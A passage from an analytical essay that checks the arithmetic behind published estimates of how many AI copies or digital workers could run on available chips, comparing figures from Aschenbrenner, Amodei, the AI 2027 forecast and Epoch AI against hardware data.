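Aschenbrenner's answer is between four and five times larger. He appears to have divided 100 million by 125 (5³), which treats the 100 million as copies that already run at 5 times human speed. They would then be equivalent to 500 million humans, five times what his price calculation supports. The slip shows in the total, because a million copies at 100 times human speed do the work of 100 million people, the same as before the trade, although he says that the extra speed carries a penalty.

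Even 220,000 such researchers would be a large workforce, and for some research their speed would be worth having fewer of them. Each one could finish a year of sequential work in under four days if it never had to wait for an experiment.

Aschenbrenner expects a much bigger gain from better algorithms. He predicts that the automated researchers will begin by making themselves 10 or 100 times faster, and that 100 million of them will soon each work at 100 times human speed. This second population is far larger than the one in his footnote:

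| Stage | Copies | Speed | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price calculation | 20 million | 5 times human | 100 million |
| Trade for speed, as he states it | 1 million | 100 times human | 100 million |
| Trade for speed, by Steinhardt's rule | 220,000 | 100 times human | 22 million |
| After a speedup, lower case | 100 million | 10 times human | 1 billion |
| After a speedup, his prediction | 100 million | 100 times human | 10 billion |

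Aschenbrenner's evidence for the speedup is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model released about a year after GPT-4. It ran about 10 times faster than GPT-4 and got similar results on tests of reasoning. He infers that if a few hundred human researchers can find a tenfold gain in a year, millions of automated ones will quickly find another.

That inference is reasonable for a model of fixed ability. It is weaker for the best model, because developers have so far used much of their savings to make models more capable. A company can use a tenfold saving to run its AI researchers ten times faster or to give each of them ten times the computation per token, but it can't do both in full. Aschenbrenner also predicts that the researchers will rapidly become smarter, which would use up some of the same savings. Unlike his 100 million, which depends on public prices, his 10 billion depends on savings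 that nobody had found when he wrote.

He describes all these numbers as a plausibility demonstration and says that the exact values "don't matter that much".

### Amodei's definition

Amodei's figure comes from his October 2024 definition of "powerful AI". He describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. In his definition, the hardware used to train the model can run "millions of instances" of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. These copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate. He summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

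In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei supports the speed figure by noting that AI systems in 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds, which he judged to be 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Larger models tend to be slower and better chips tend to be faster, and he observed that the two effects had roughly cancelled out. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument about prices.

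The footnote is right about reading and typing. A person reads a page of about 500 words in around two minutes, so the model is about 60 times faster. Someone typing 40 words a minute needs over 12 minutes to produce the page, nearly 40 times as long as the model. The model's advantage over human thought is smaller. At 20 seconds a page it writes 1,500 words a minute, only about 4 times the 380 words a minute that Steinhardt and Epoch AI assume for human thought. Aschenbrenner assumes a slower monologue, which would make the same model 20 times faster. Since a reasoning model thinks by writing tokens, the comparison with thought seems better for research or planning, and by that measure Amodei's range starts too high for the systems he was describing.

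Amodei offers no calculation for the number of copies. He says only that it matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027, and doesn't specify whose projections he used, how large the model would be or how many tokens each copy would generate.

We can still check the number against the hypothetical company used earlier, which runs 1 million copies at 10 times human speed on 250,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, 3 million copies would need 750,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2025, though Amodei has in mind a single cluster. At 100 times human speed, 3 million copies would need at least 7.5 million H100-equivalents, and considerably more under Steinhardt's rule. Millions of copies therefore look plausible for 2027 at the low end of Amodei's speed range, but the high end would require either a model that takes much less compute to run or about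 half of the world's AI chips as of January 2026.

### Fifty million people

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats the definition word for word and adds a population figure. He asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world around 2027, with "say, 50 million people", all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist.

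Amodei doesn't explain how the 50 million relate to the "millions of instances" in his definition a few paragraphs earlier, and Fortune (2026) reported both figures without connecting them. They can fit together in two ways. The 50 million may be human-equivalents, equal to 5 million copies working at 10 times human speed or 500,000 at 100 times. Or they may be copies, each working at least 10 times as fast as a person, in which case the country does the work of at least 500 million people.

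Amodei's wording suggests that his 50 million is a number of copies, not adjusted for speed. After giving the population, he asks the reader to imagine "further" that the country has an advantage in time, because AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans. If he had already multiplied by speed to reach 50 million, he would be counting speed twice. On the other hand, few people would describe 50 million copies as "millions", and the word "say" suggests a round number chosen to make the country easy to picture, so the figure should not be treated as an estimate of anything very precise.

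The speed is no clearer than the count. In the same essay, Amodei gives 10 to 100 times human speed in the definition and "hundreds of times faster" in the thought experiment, yet he concludes that the country can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Delays might explain the difference, since a copy that thinks 200 times faster than a person may lose most of its lead while waiting for software, experiments or other copies. He allows for such waiting in the definition, but he doesn't say that this is how he gets from hundreds to ten.

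By June 2026, Amodei had doubled his figure from five months earlier. *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes "a virtual country of 100 million geniuses", with groups of 10 million assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence work and general science. Amodei uses the scenario to argue that a nation with powerful AI would overwhelm one without it. He doesn't explain the increase, show a calculation or say how fast the geniuses would run. The figure equals Aschenbrenner's, but there is no sign that Amodei took it from him. More chips could justify the doubling, but he introduces both numbers so casually that he may just have picked another round one.

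His various statements allow these totals, if "millions" means at least 2 million and fewer than 10 million, and "hundreds of times" means at least 200:

| Amodei's wording | Copies | Speed | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Millions of instances", lowest reading | 2 million | 10 times human | 20 million |
| "Millions of instances", highest reading | 9 million | 100 times human | 900 million |
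| 50 million people, speed already included | 500,000 to 5 million | 100 to 10 times human | 50 million |
| 50 million people as copies, ten actions to one | 50 million | 10 times human | 500 million |
| 50 million people as copies, top of the defined range | 50 million | 100 times human | 5 billion |
| 50 million people as copies, "hundreds of times faster" | 50 million | 200 times human | 10 billion |
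| 100 million geniuses, speed already included | 1 million to 10 million | 100 to 10 times human | 100 million |
| 100 million geniuses as copies, defined range | 100 million | 10 to 100 times human | 1 billion to 10 billion |

The estimates range from 20 million to 10 billion, a factor of 500, and almost all of that spread comes from wording. Amodei could remove most of it by saying whether his geniuses are copies or human-equivalents. If they are human-equivalents, his two later figures lie within the range of the 2024 definition and close to Aschenbrenner's 83 million to 100 million. If they are copies running at the speeds he defined, his 2026 country does the work of 500 million to 10 billion people. A single 2027 training cluster would be much too small to run the upper part of that range with a model like the hypothetical company's. Even 50 million copies at 10 times human speed would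 take 12.5 million H100-equivalents, most of the world's supply in January 2026.

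## Why does AI 2027 count only hundreds of thousands of copies?

The count in the *AI 2027* scenario is low because it covers only the AI researchers inside OpenBrain, a fictional company that automates its own research during 2027. These AI researchers run on 6% of the company's chips and think many times faster than people. In early 2027, they are also copies of a model at least 30 times larger than Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5. The scenario's numbers come from Dean's April 2025 forecast. Unlike Amodei, Dean shows nearly all of his calculations, from the world's chip production down to the memory on a single chip.

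### From the world's chips to 6% of one company's

Dean estimates the world's stock of AI chips at 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and expects it to reach 100 million by the end of 2027, growing by a factor of 2.25 a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.35 and higher production 1.65. He expects production to be limited by fast memory and by the advanced packaging that joins it to processors. He thinks manufacturers could double their capacity in both every year, but would lose part of the gain because each new generation is harder to make.

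He expects the leading company's share of this stock to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% by the end of 2027, as income from AI agents pays for more chips. He uses an average of 15 million H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2027, and 6% of that is 900,000, which he rounds to 1 million.

Dean uses 6% because he expects that once AIs do the research, the company will have plenty of researchers but too little hardware to test their ideas. An extra chip would then be more useful for running experiments than for running another researcher. In the last quarter, he gives 35% of the company's computation to experiments, 22% to producing training data, 20% to training, 13% to customers and 4% to monitoring the AIs. His estimate for research automation starts at about 1% in 2024.

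The argument explains why the share should be small, but not why it should be 6% rather than 3% or 12%. Dean calls this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast", and the number of copies is proportional to the share. If the company ran researchers on all its chips, his 600,000 copies for the last quarter would become 10 million.

### Counting bandwidth instead of FLOP

Up to this point, Dean measures hardware by its arithmetic speed. To count copies, he switches to memory bandwidth, which usually limits text generation. For every token, a chip has to read the shared parameters and the copy's own KV cache, a stored record of the text so far that saves the model from processing it again.

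Dean does the calculation for a specialised chip that didn't exist when he wrote, which he expects the leading company to design with the help of its own AIs. It would have 100 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 and 200 times the bandwidth, reading 720 terabytes (TB) a second, and hold 17.8 TB of memory. That high ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed favours running models. Nvidia's B200 has 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed but only 2.2 times its bandwidth. If the company had to use chips with the B200's ratio, the same 6% would provide less than half as much bandwidth.

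His example has 1,000 of these chips and a model with 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the model takes up 5 TB on each chip. Dean sets aside another 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for caches. He assumes that each copy has 20,000 tokens of earlier text in memory. For each of those tokens the model stores a key and a value in each of its 250 layers. Both would be 50,000 numbers long, but a common technique for sharing them cuts the storage to a tenth:

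20,000 tokens × 50,000 numbers × 250 layers × 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 bytes = 25 gigabytes (GB) per copy

11 TB ÷ 25 GB = 440 copies per chip

440 × 1,000 chips = 440,000 copies

To produce one token for every copy, a chip reads all 5 TB of parameters and all 11 TB of caches:

720 TB per second ÷ 16 TB = 45 tokens per second

Memory capacity matters as much as bandwidth here. Dean also lists the Cerebras WSE-3, a wafer-sized chip with 5,800 times the H100's bandwidth but only 44 GB of memory. One copy's cache would fill more than half of that memory.

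At the other extreme, the company could use the same 1,000 chips to make each copy as fast as possible. Dean spreads each set of parameters over 10 chips and lets only 10 copies share it. That makes 100 sets and 1,000 copies. The caches of 10 copies take up just 0.25 TB, so the chips read about 5.3 TB for each round of tokens:

10 × 720 TB per second ÷ 5.3 TB ≈ 1,350 tokens per second

Each copy is 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls by a factor of about 15. It falls because so few copies share the parameters. The chips read about 36 GB for each token they produce with 440 copies per set, and 525 GB with 10 copies.

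By the same arithmetic, a company could avoid most of that loss. If it spread each set of parameters over 10 chips but still ran 440 copies on each set, it would have 44,000 copies at 450 tokens a second, with the same total output as the slowest arrangement. Steinhardt's rule would allow only about 14,000 copies at that speed. The difference probably comes from the time chips need to exchange data, which Dean's example leaves out. He acknowledges he didn't fully account for these delays, but doubts they would change his results much.

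### Two limits the example misses

Dean's chip would run out of arithmetic before it ran out of bandwidth. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs 2 FLOP per parameter:

440 copies × 45 tokens per second × 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per token ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The chip's rating of 100 H100s equals 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. A chip's speed usually rises in proportion as the numbers get shorter, so this one might reach 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers. At that speed, the example needs 100% utilisation to run 440 copies at 45 tokens a second. Epoch AI's range for chips running models is 5% to 30%, and at 30% the chip could run about 130 copies at the same rate.

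A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token would ease the problem. Dean treats a model with 20 trillion parameters, 2.5 trillion of them active, as equivalent to a dense model with 10 trillion. It needs a quarter of the dense model's arithmetic, but its full set of parameters takes up 10 TB and leaves room for only 240 caches on each chip. With either model, 440,000 looks two or three times too high for 1,000 chips.

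The assumption of 20,000 tokens has a larger effect. At the 262,000 tokens that Epoch AI's index assumes for an agent, a cache would take up 328 GB in Dean's model, so a chip would have room for 33 copies. Developers could recover some of the loss by designing models that store less for each token.

### The forecast for 2027

Dean assumes that the company will balance more copies against faster ones, giving roughly equal weight to each. His forecast for each quarter follows, with the last two rows calculated from his figures. The speed multiplier is based on his estimate that humans think at 10 words, or about 13 tokens, a second.

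| 2027 | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's hardware (H100-equivalents) | 7 million | 9 million | 12 million | 15 million |
| Share running AI researchers (H100-equivalents) | 400,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1 million |
| Specialised chips needed | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Model size (parameters) | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 5 trillion | 2 trillion |
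| Concurrent copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second per copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Speed multiplier | 17 | 22 | 27 | 32 |
| Total tokens per second | 69 million | 116 million | 180 million | 258 million |

He expects each chip to cost $600,000, so the hardware for the last quarter would cost $6 billion, or $10,000 per copy. Data centre buildings and electricity would be extra.

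"Hundreds of thousands" therefore partly reflects a choice about how fast to run each copy. By the arithmetic of his example, the 4,000 chips of the first quarter could run 1.76 million copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 4,000 copies at 1,350.

The model shrinks because Dean expects the AI researchers to find much more efficient algorithms. By December, the 2-trillion-parameter model is supposed to be vastly more capable than January's 10-trillion-parameter model. To estimate the original size, he starts with a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 1,000 times larger than GPT-4's. He then multiplies an estimated 200 billion active parameters for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, by the square root of 1,000. That gives 6.3 trillion, which he rounds up to 10 trillion.

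Dean doesn't say how he arranged the copies on the chips, but his numbers for the first quarter fit 1,000 sets of parameters, each spread over 4 chips and shared by 300 copies. The chips then read 5 TB of parameters and 7.5 TB of caches for each round of tokens:

4 × 720 TB per second ÷ 12.5 TB = 230 tokens per second

The second quarter fits in the same way, with 400 copies on each set of 6 chips. For the last two quarters, this method comes within 7% of his speeds only if the parameters shrink and the caches don't. That assumption seems too pessimistic, since a smaller model normally has fewer or narrower layers and stores less for each token.

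### One million copies in the summary

The table doesn't match the 1 million copies at 50 times human speed in Dean's summary. Those copies would each produce 500 words, or 667 tokens, a second. Their combined 667 million tokens a second is 2.6 times the output in the table's last column, though both figures assume the same 6% of the company's hardware. In the body of the forecast, he also gives the 2027 average as about 300,000 copies at 20 times human speed, which fits only the beginning of the year.

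A smaller cache could explain the summary's figure. If each copy needed 10 GB instead of 25 GB, the last quarter's chips could run 1 million copies at about 655 tokens a second. Dean doesn't make this argument, so the two figures may come from different drafts. The table is better to cite, because readers can trace most of it back to his inputs. The summary's figure equals 50 million human-equivalents, half of Aschenbrenner's 100 million.

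### Agent-3 and Agent-4

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027. Agent-3 can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do. According to a footnote, the copies think 30 times as fast as humans, and the model is comparable to one with 10 trillion parameters. By June there are 250,000 copies, still on 6% of the company's hardware. In September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, at about 50 times human speed.

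| Source | Date | Copies | Speed multiplier | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000 | 30 | 80 million |
| Forecast table | January–March 2027 | 300,000 | 17 | 69 million |
| Scenario, Agent-3 | June 2027 | 250,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Forecast table | April–June 2027 | 400,000 | 22 | 116 million |
| Scenario, Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 | 50 | 200 million |
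| Forecast table | July–September 2027 | 500,000 | 27 | 180 million |
| Forecast table | October–December 2027 | 600,000 | 32 | 258 million |
| Forecast summary | End of 2027 | 1 million | 50 | 667 million |

The scenario always has fewer copies than the table for the same quarter. But where it gives a speed, its copies are faster, and their total output is within about 16% of the table's. OpenBrain is using almost the same hardware to run fewer copies faster. Only the summary's figure of one million copies needs a different explanation.

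In the scenario, it can also take several copies to make one worker. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30-fold, or four copies per coder. But a footnote gives an average of about eight copies per automated coder, which would make 25,000 coders. AI 2027 doesn't explain the difference. It also predicts that this workforce would speed up progress in algorithms only fourfold at first, partly because experiments take so much hardware.

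### How the hardware forecast has held up

Epoch AI has since published estimates that can be used to check Dean's hardware figures. Dean and Epoch AI define an H100-equivalent slightly differently, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the choice of measure makes little difference for most chips. Epoch AI's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and some of the chips it counts may not be installed yet.

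Dean forecast that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later, which implies about 22 million at the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the actual figure for that date at 20.2 million, well within the margin of error. Dean's starting figure was too high, and the growth he expected was too slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while Dean expected it to roughly double.

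His 100 million for the end of 2027 also looks reachable. Additions to the stock have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Suppose the stock was 15 million at the end of 2025, and two thirds of it arrived that year:

15 million + 25 million in 2026 + 62.5 million in 2027 = 102.5 million

With the same growth, 20 million becomes 137 million. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant.

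The forecast for the leading company has been just as accurate so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Dean's figures imply about 1.6 million for the leader at that time. OpenAI's computing capacity would have to grow a little under threefold a year to reach 15 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2027. It grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. OpenAI has also committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, more than the $30 billion to $40 billion Dean projected.

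Dean was less accurate about individual companies. He expected xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI) to add 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it was using only 615,000 at the end of that year. He also expected Google's share of the world's chips to fall from 21% to 18% by 2027, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts it at about 25%.

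These data provide little evidence about the 6%, but they do affect the rest of the company's hardware budget. Dean estimated that OpenAI would use 30% of its hardware to serve customers in 2025, and Epoch AI puts the share at about half. If serving customers keeps using that much, the company can't also devote 35% to experiments and 42% to training and training data. It could still devote 6% to AI researchers, but Dean stopped at 6% to balance researchers against experiments, and that balance would change.

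OpenAI's lead is also smaller than the leading company's in the scenario. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had 1.19 million. Lifland (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimates that the top American companies are zero to two months apart, compared with three to nine months in the scenario. Several companies might therefore run this many copies at about the same time, and the industry total would then be a few times Dean's count.

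### New dates, but no new count

Eli Lifland co-wrote the scenario, and his review is the closest thing to an official check on its forecast. He found that computation was growing mostly on pace, but that progress on all the scenario's quantitative predictions together ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. He moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in training computation and staff. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the scenario's publisher, the AI Futures Project, made the group's timelines slightly shorter again. The group doesn't appear to have issued a new count of copies.

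The largest training run was the possible exception to Lifland's verdict on computation. In February 2026, his best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Dean's figure of 10 trillion parameters depends on training runs growing much faster than that. If the leading models of 2027 have fewer parameters, each copy will need less memory and arithmetic, and the same chips could run more copies.

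A delay in developing automated researchers would also raise the count, because the company would have more chips by the time they arrived. Dean expects growth in chip production to slow after 2027, when factories run short of capacity to make the silicon itself, but his rates still imply that manufacturers would add about 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, doubling the world's stock. If automated researchers arrived a year late, a company with the same share of the world's chips could start with twice as many copies of the same model.

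## How many digital workers could OpenAI have run in 2025?

Dean had to guess what hardware a fictional company would have in 2027 and what model it would run. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) made a similar calculation in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, but for a real company and a model it had already released. They estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run GPT-5 as 7 million digital workers, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 400,000 and around 300 million.

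One digital worker produces as much as a person does in an eight-hour day, counting only tasks that AI could already do. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because people's jobs also include tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do however much computation it used. The authors call the calculation speculative and published it in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter in which staff give their own views, not necessarily the organisation's.

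### Two routes to 19 trillion tokens a day

The authors first estimated how much text GPT-5 produced each day, once from OpenAI's chips and once from its customers' use.

For the chips, they relied on reporting by The Information, a technology news site. It led them to a total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 800,000 to 1.4 million. About 44% of these, or 480,000, were running models for users. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI stores the model's numbers in 8 bits, or in 4 bits on newer chips that allow it. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. The assumed utilisation of 5% to 30% comes partly from estimates for Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, two models that anyone can download. A value of 12% reproduces the authors' daily total:

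480,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds × 0.12 ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP per day

10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token ≈ 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens per day

They round this to between 10 and 100 trillion. If utilisation also varies over its full range, the result is between 7 and 250 trillion.

The second route starts from ChatGPT, which handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier. Growth at that rate would bring it to about 4 billion a day by September. The authors assume 4,000 tokens per message, and add a quarter for customers who reach the model through their own software:

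4 billion messages × 4,000 tokens × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens per day

The 4,000-token figure is the weakest number here. It is about 3,000 words, far longer than a typical chat reply. It may include the reasoning that GPT-5 writes before it answers, but the post doesn't explain the figure. Halving it would halve the total.

Combining the two routes gives a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second. Dean forecasts that his fictional company's AI researchers will produce 258 million tokens a second at the end of 2027. OpenAI may therefore have been producing nearly as much text two years earlier, though with a much less capable model.

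The two estimates are encouragingly close given how different their inputs are. However, the chip-based estimate measures how much text OpenAI could have produced, while the message-based estimate measures how much it did produce. The chip-based estimate should be higher because a company needs spare capacity for busy hours, and it is the one that matters for how many workers OpenAI could have run.

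The authors also compare their total with Google's. Google reported that its models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, which the authors put at around 35 trillion a day. This check now looks weak because Google's totals very likely include the tokens its models read, according to Luke Emberson and Sevilla in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026). They assume 8,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written. At that ratio, Google's models wrote under 4 trillion tokens a day in July 2025, about a fifth of the estimate for OpenAI.

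Emberson and Sevilla's own calculation is a better check. They modelled how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, could run Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. They adjusted the calculation to match 111 test runs of an earlier version of Kimi. They estimated that the Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text each request contained.

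There were about 3.4 million of those chips, each with about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, or about 8.5 million H100-equivalents in total. OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents are about 5.6% of that total. At the same rate, they could generate between 2.4 trillion and 98 trillion tokens a day, so 19 trillion is plausible. But the low end of the range is for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which is typical of agents working through long tasks. If every digital worker needed that much input, OpenAI could produce only about an eighth of the 19 trillion. Epoch AI acknowledges in a note that a better calculation might count memory bandwidth directly, as Dean did.

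### From tokens to workers

The next step is to decide how many tokens make up one person's working day. The authors considered counting the words people speak or write, but people think far more than they speak, so this would make a day's work look too small and the number of digital workers too large. They used a thinking speed of 380 words a minute instead:

380 words × 60 minutes × 8 hours ≈ 182,000 words ≈ 240,000 tokens per day

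19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

To avoid treating each GPT-5 token as worth one token of human thought, the authors also used the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 typically spends on an hour-long METR task:

100,000 to 1 million tokens × 8 hours = 800,000 to 8 million tokens per day

19 trillion ÷ 8 million = 2.4 million workers

19 trillion ÷ 800,000 = 24 million workers

The METR conversion multiplies by eight, which assumes that a day's work takes eight times as many tokens as an hour's. Even for software, that may not hold, because longer tasks may involve more backtracking. The conversion also treats software as typical of everything GPT-5 can do. Translation takes GPT-5 far fewer tokens, so even 80 million could be too low for that kind of work.

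Neither conversion shows that the tokens OpenAI sold in 2025 did this much work. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which it converts to about 1 million written tokens per employee per day. If GPT-5's rate on METR's tasks applied, each employee would have had the help of between one-eighth and one and a quarter digital workers. Meta may have got much less work from these tokens, since people also use tokens on failed attempts, discarded drafts and questions they wouldn't have paid a person to answer.

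### Why the interval is so wide

The top of the 90% interval is about 750 times the bottom. Four of the inputs account for most of the uncertainty:

| Input | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total hardware | 800,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents | 1.75 |
| Utilisation | 5% to 30% | 6 |
| Computation per token | 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP | 6 |
| Tokens per hour of human work | 30,000 to 1 million | 33 |

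Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 2,100. The interval is narrower than that because the inputs are unlikely to reach their extremes together, and because the estimate based on ChatGPT messages doesn't depend on the first three. OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing GPT-5's size and daily token count. The uncertainty in the last row, which is the largest, would remain because the number of tokens needed to replace an hour of human work differs from task to task.

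The post combines the two conversions to avoid relying too heavily on either. The weights are in the accompanying code, but the result suggests that the METR conversion had more influence. The midpoint of METR's range of 2.4 million to 24 million is 7.5 million on a logarithmic scale, which suits estimates this uncertain. That is close to the final median of 7 million, whereas an even blend of 7.5 million and 80 million would have a median of roughly 24 million. The thinking-speed conversion therefore seems to have raised the top of the interval without changing the median much.

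OpenAI uses a median of about 340,000 tokens to match an hour of human work, 11 times as many as a person would produce by thinking for an hour.

### Traces of a larger estimate

For comparison, the authors also divide OpenAI's computation by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, and get around 100,000 workers:

10²⁵ FLOP per day ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 116,000

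They describe this as "around 500× smaller than our estimate", but 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000. The comparison also mixes units, because dividing by 86,400 seconds counts brains that run day and night, while the 7 million digital workers have eight-hour days. If the brains also worked eight-hour days, the brain method would give about 350,000 workers, and 7 million is 20 times that.

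The summary of the post doesn't match its main result either. According to an archived abstract of the post by Denain and colleagues, OpenAI could deploy "tens of millions of digital workers". The same sentence was still in Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, at the end of May 2026, so it isn't an archivist's mistake.

Both oddities would make sense if the median had once been about 50 million, which is 500 times 100,000. So would the post's remark that the world's working population is two orders of magnitude (about 100 times) larger than its figure of 7 million. With roughly 3.5 billion workers in the world, the ratio is 500 for 7 million and 70 for 50 million. The most likely explanation is that the authors lowered the median late and missed a few sentences that depended on the old one, but this is only an inference, since the post has no correction note. The summary could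 also be a loose description of the two conversions, which both reach into the tens of millions.

The 7 million estimate is the one to cite, because the paper states it at the start and again with the result. It should be cited with its interval, which easily includes 50 million.

### Newer hardware figures

Epoch AI doesn't appear to have revised the estimate, but it has improved its data on OpenAI's hardware, the first input to the estimate. Its October 2026 report on AI agents contains a separate calculation.

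In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. If growth was steady, OpenAI had about 1.2 million at the end of September 2025, close to the 1.1 million that Denain and his co-authors assumed. Epoch AI now thinks that about half of OpenAI's computation in 2025 went to running models, slightly more than the earlier 44%. The two changes raise the hardware for running models from 480,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents. That would increase the estimated number of workers by a quarter, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in the other inputs.

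The choice of date affects the estimate more than the correction does. By the end of December, half of OpenAI's hardware was equivalent to 870,000 H100s. With the same model and the same number of tokens per chip, the estimate would rise from 7 million workers in early autumn to about 13 million.

### A cross-check from prices

caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, a post on a personal blog, uses prices to estimate how much chip time replaces an hour of expert work. Working from METR's published costs, the blogger calculates that $80 spent on AI models did about as much as 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 an hour. This applies only to tasks that the models could already complete. Renting an H100 from Amazon's cloud service cost about twice as much, so an hour of expert work takes about half an H100-hour.

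The blogger applied this rate to the world's chips, but it also works for OpenAI's:

480,000 H100-equivalents ÷ 0.5 = 960,000 human-equivalents, running nonstop

960,000 × 3 = 2.9 million workers on an eight-hour day

That is less than half of Epoch AI's median, though well inside its interval. Both estimates rest on METR's tests, so they are not fully independent. The blogger's estimate does not require guesses about GPT-5's size and utilisation, but it depends on the rental price. Davidson's price of $1 an hour for an A100 implies about $3 for an H100. At that price, $6 buys two hours of chip time, and the estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce falls to 720,000. Like Aschenbrenner's token prices, the $6 also covers staff and profit, so the real chip time may be shorter and the count higher.

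For the world as a whole, caseymilkweed estimates that the 4 million H100-equivalents available at the end of 2024 could run 8 million digital workers, equal to about 1% of the world's roughly 1 billion knowledge workers. Because digital workers never stop, those 8 million amount to 24 million people working eight-hour days, or 2.4%. The blogger expected the share to rise tenfold a year as models got cheaper to run, reaching 100% in 2027. This assumes that the savings go into running more workers, but companies have spent much of the savings on running more capable models.

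The post also quotes token counts from eight-hour agent runs on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. On average, agents wrote about 500,000 tokens and read 29 million per run. If one such run counted as a day's work, 19 trillion written tokens a day would equal 38 million workers. If the 19 trillion included input, they would equal about 640,000. Epoch AI prices GPT-5's tokens on METR's tasks as written text, which suggests that its conversion leaves input out. But chips still have to process the input, so when an agent reads 58 tokens for every one it writes, counting only written tokens can make the workforce look much larger than the chips could support.

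## How many agents could the chips shipped through 2027 run?

Jason Li's report *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, which Epoch AI published on 2 October 2026, bases its estimate on chip memory instead of written tokens. Epoch AI's research list, *Economic impact of AI*, gives the result as 33 million to 171 million concurrent agents using frontier models (the most capable ones available), or billions using efficient open models.

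### From memory to agents

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast type of memory mounted beside the processor, and its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. According to Li and Bye's summary, the report uses projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300s or similar chips could be made. It then multiplies the number of chips by the number of agents one GB300 can run to get the total number of agents. The agents-per-chip figure is based partly on the cost of an agent-hour and on serving benchmarks, which test how well hardware runs a model for many users at once.

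Each agent is a session of a model like Meta's Muse or those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. The count assumes that every chip runs agents and none trains models. If only half the chips ran models, as at OpenAI in 2025, the frontier range would fall to between 17 million and 86 million. The count also includes the whole industry's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and the same share of these chips could run between 7 million and 51 million agents.

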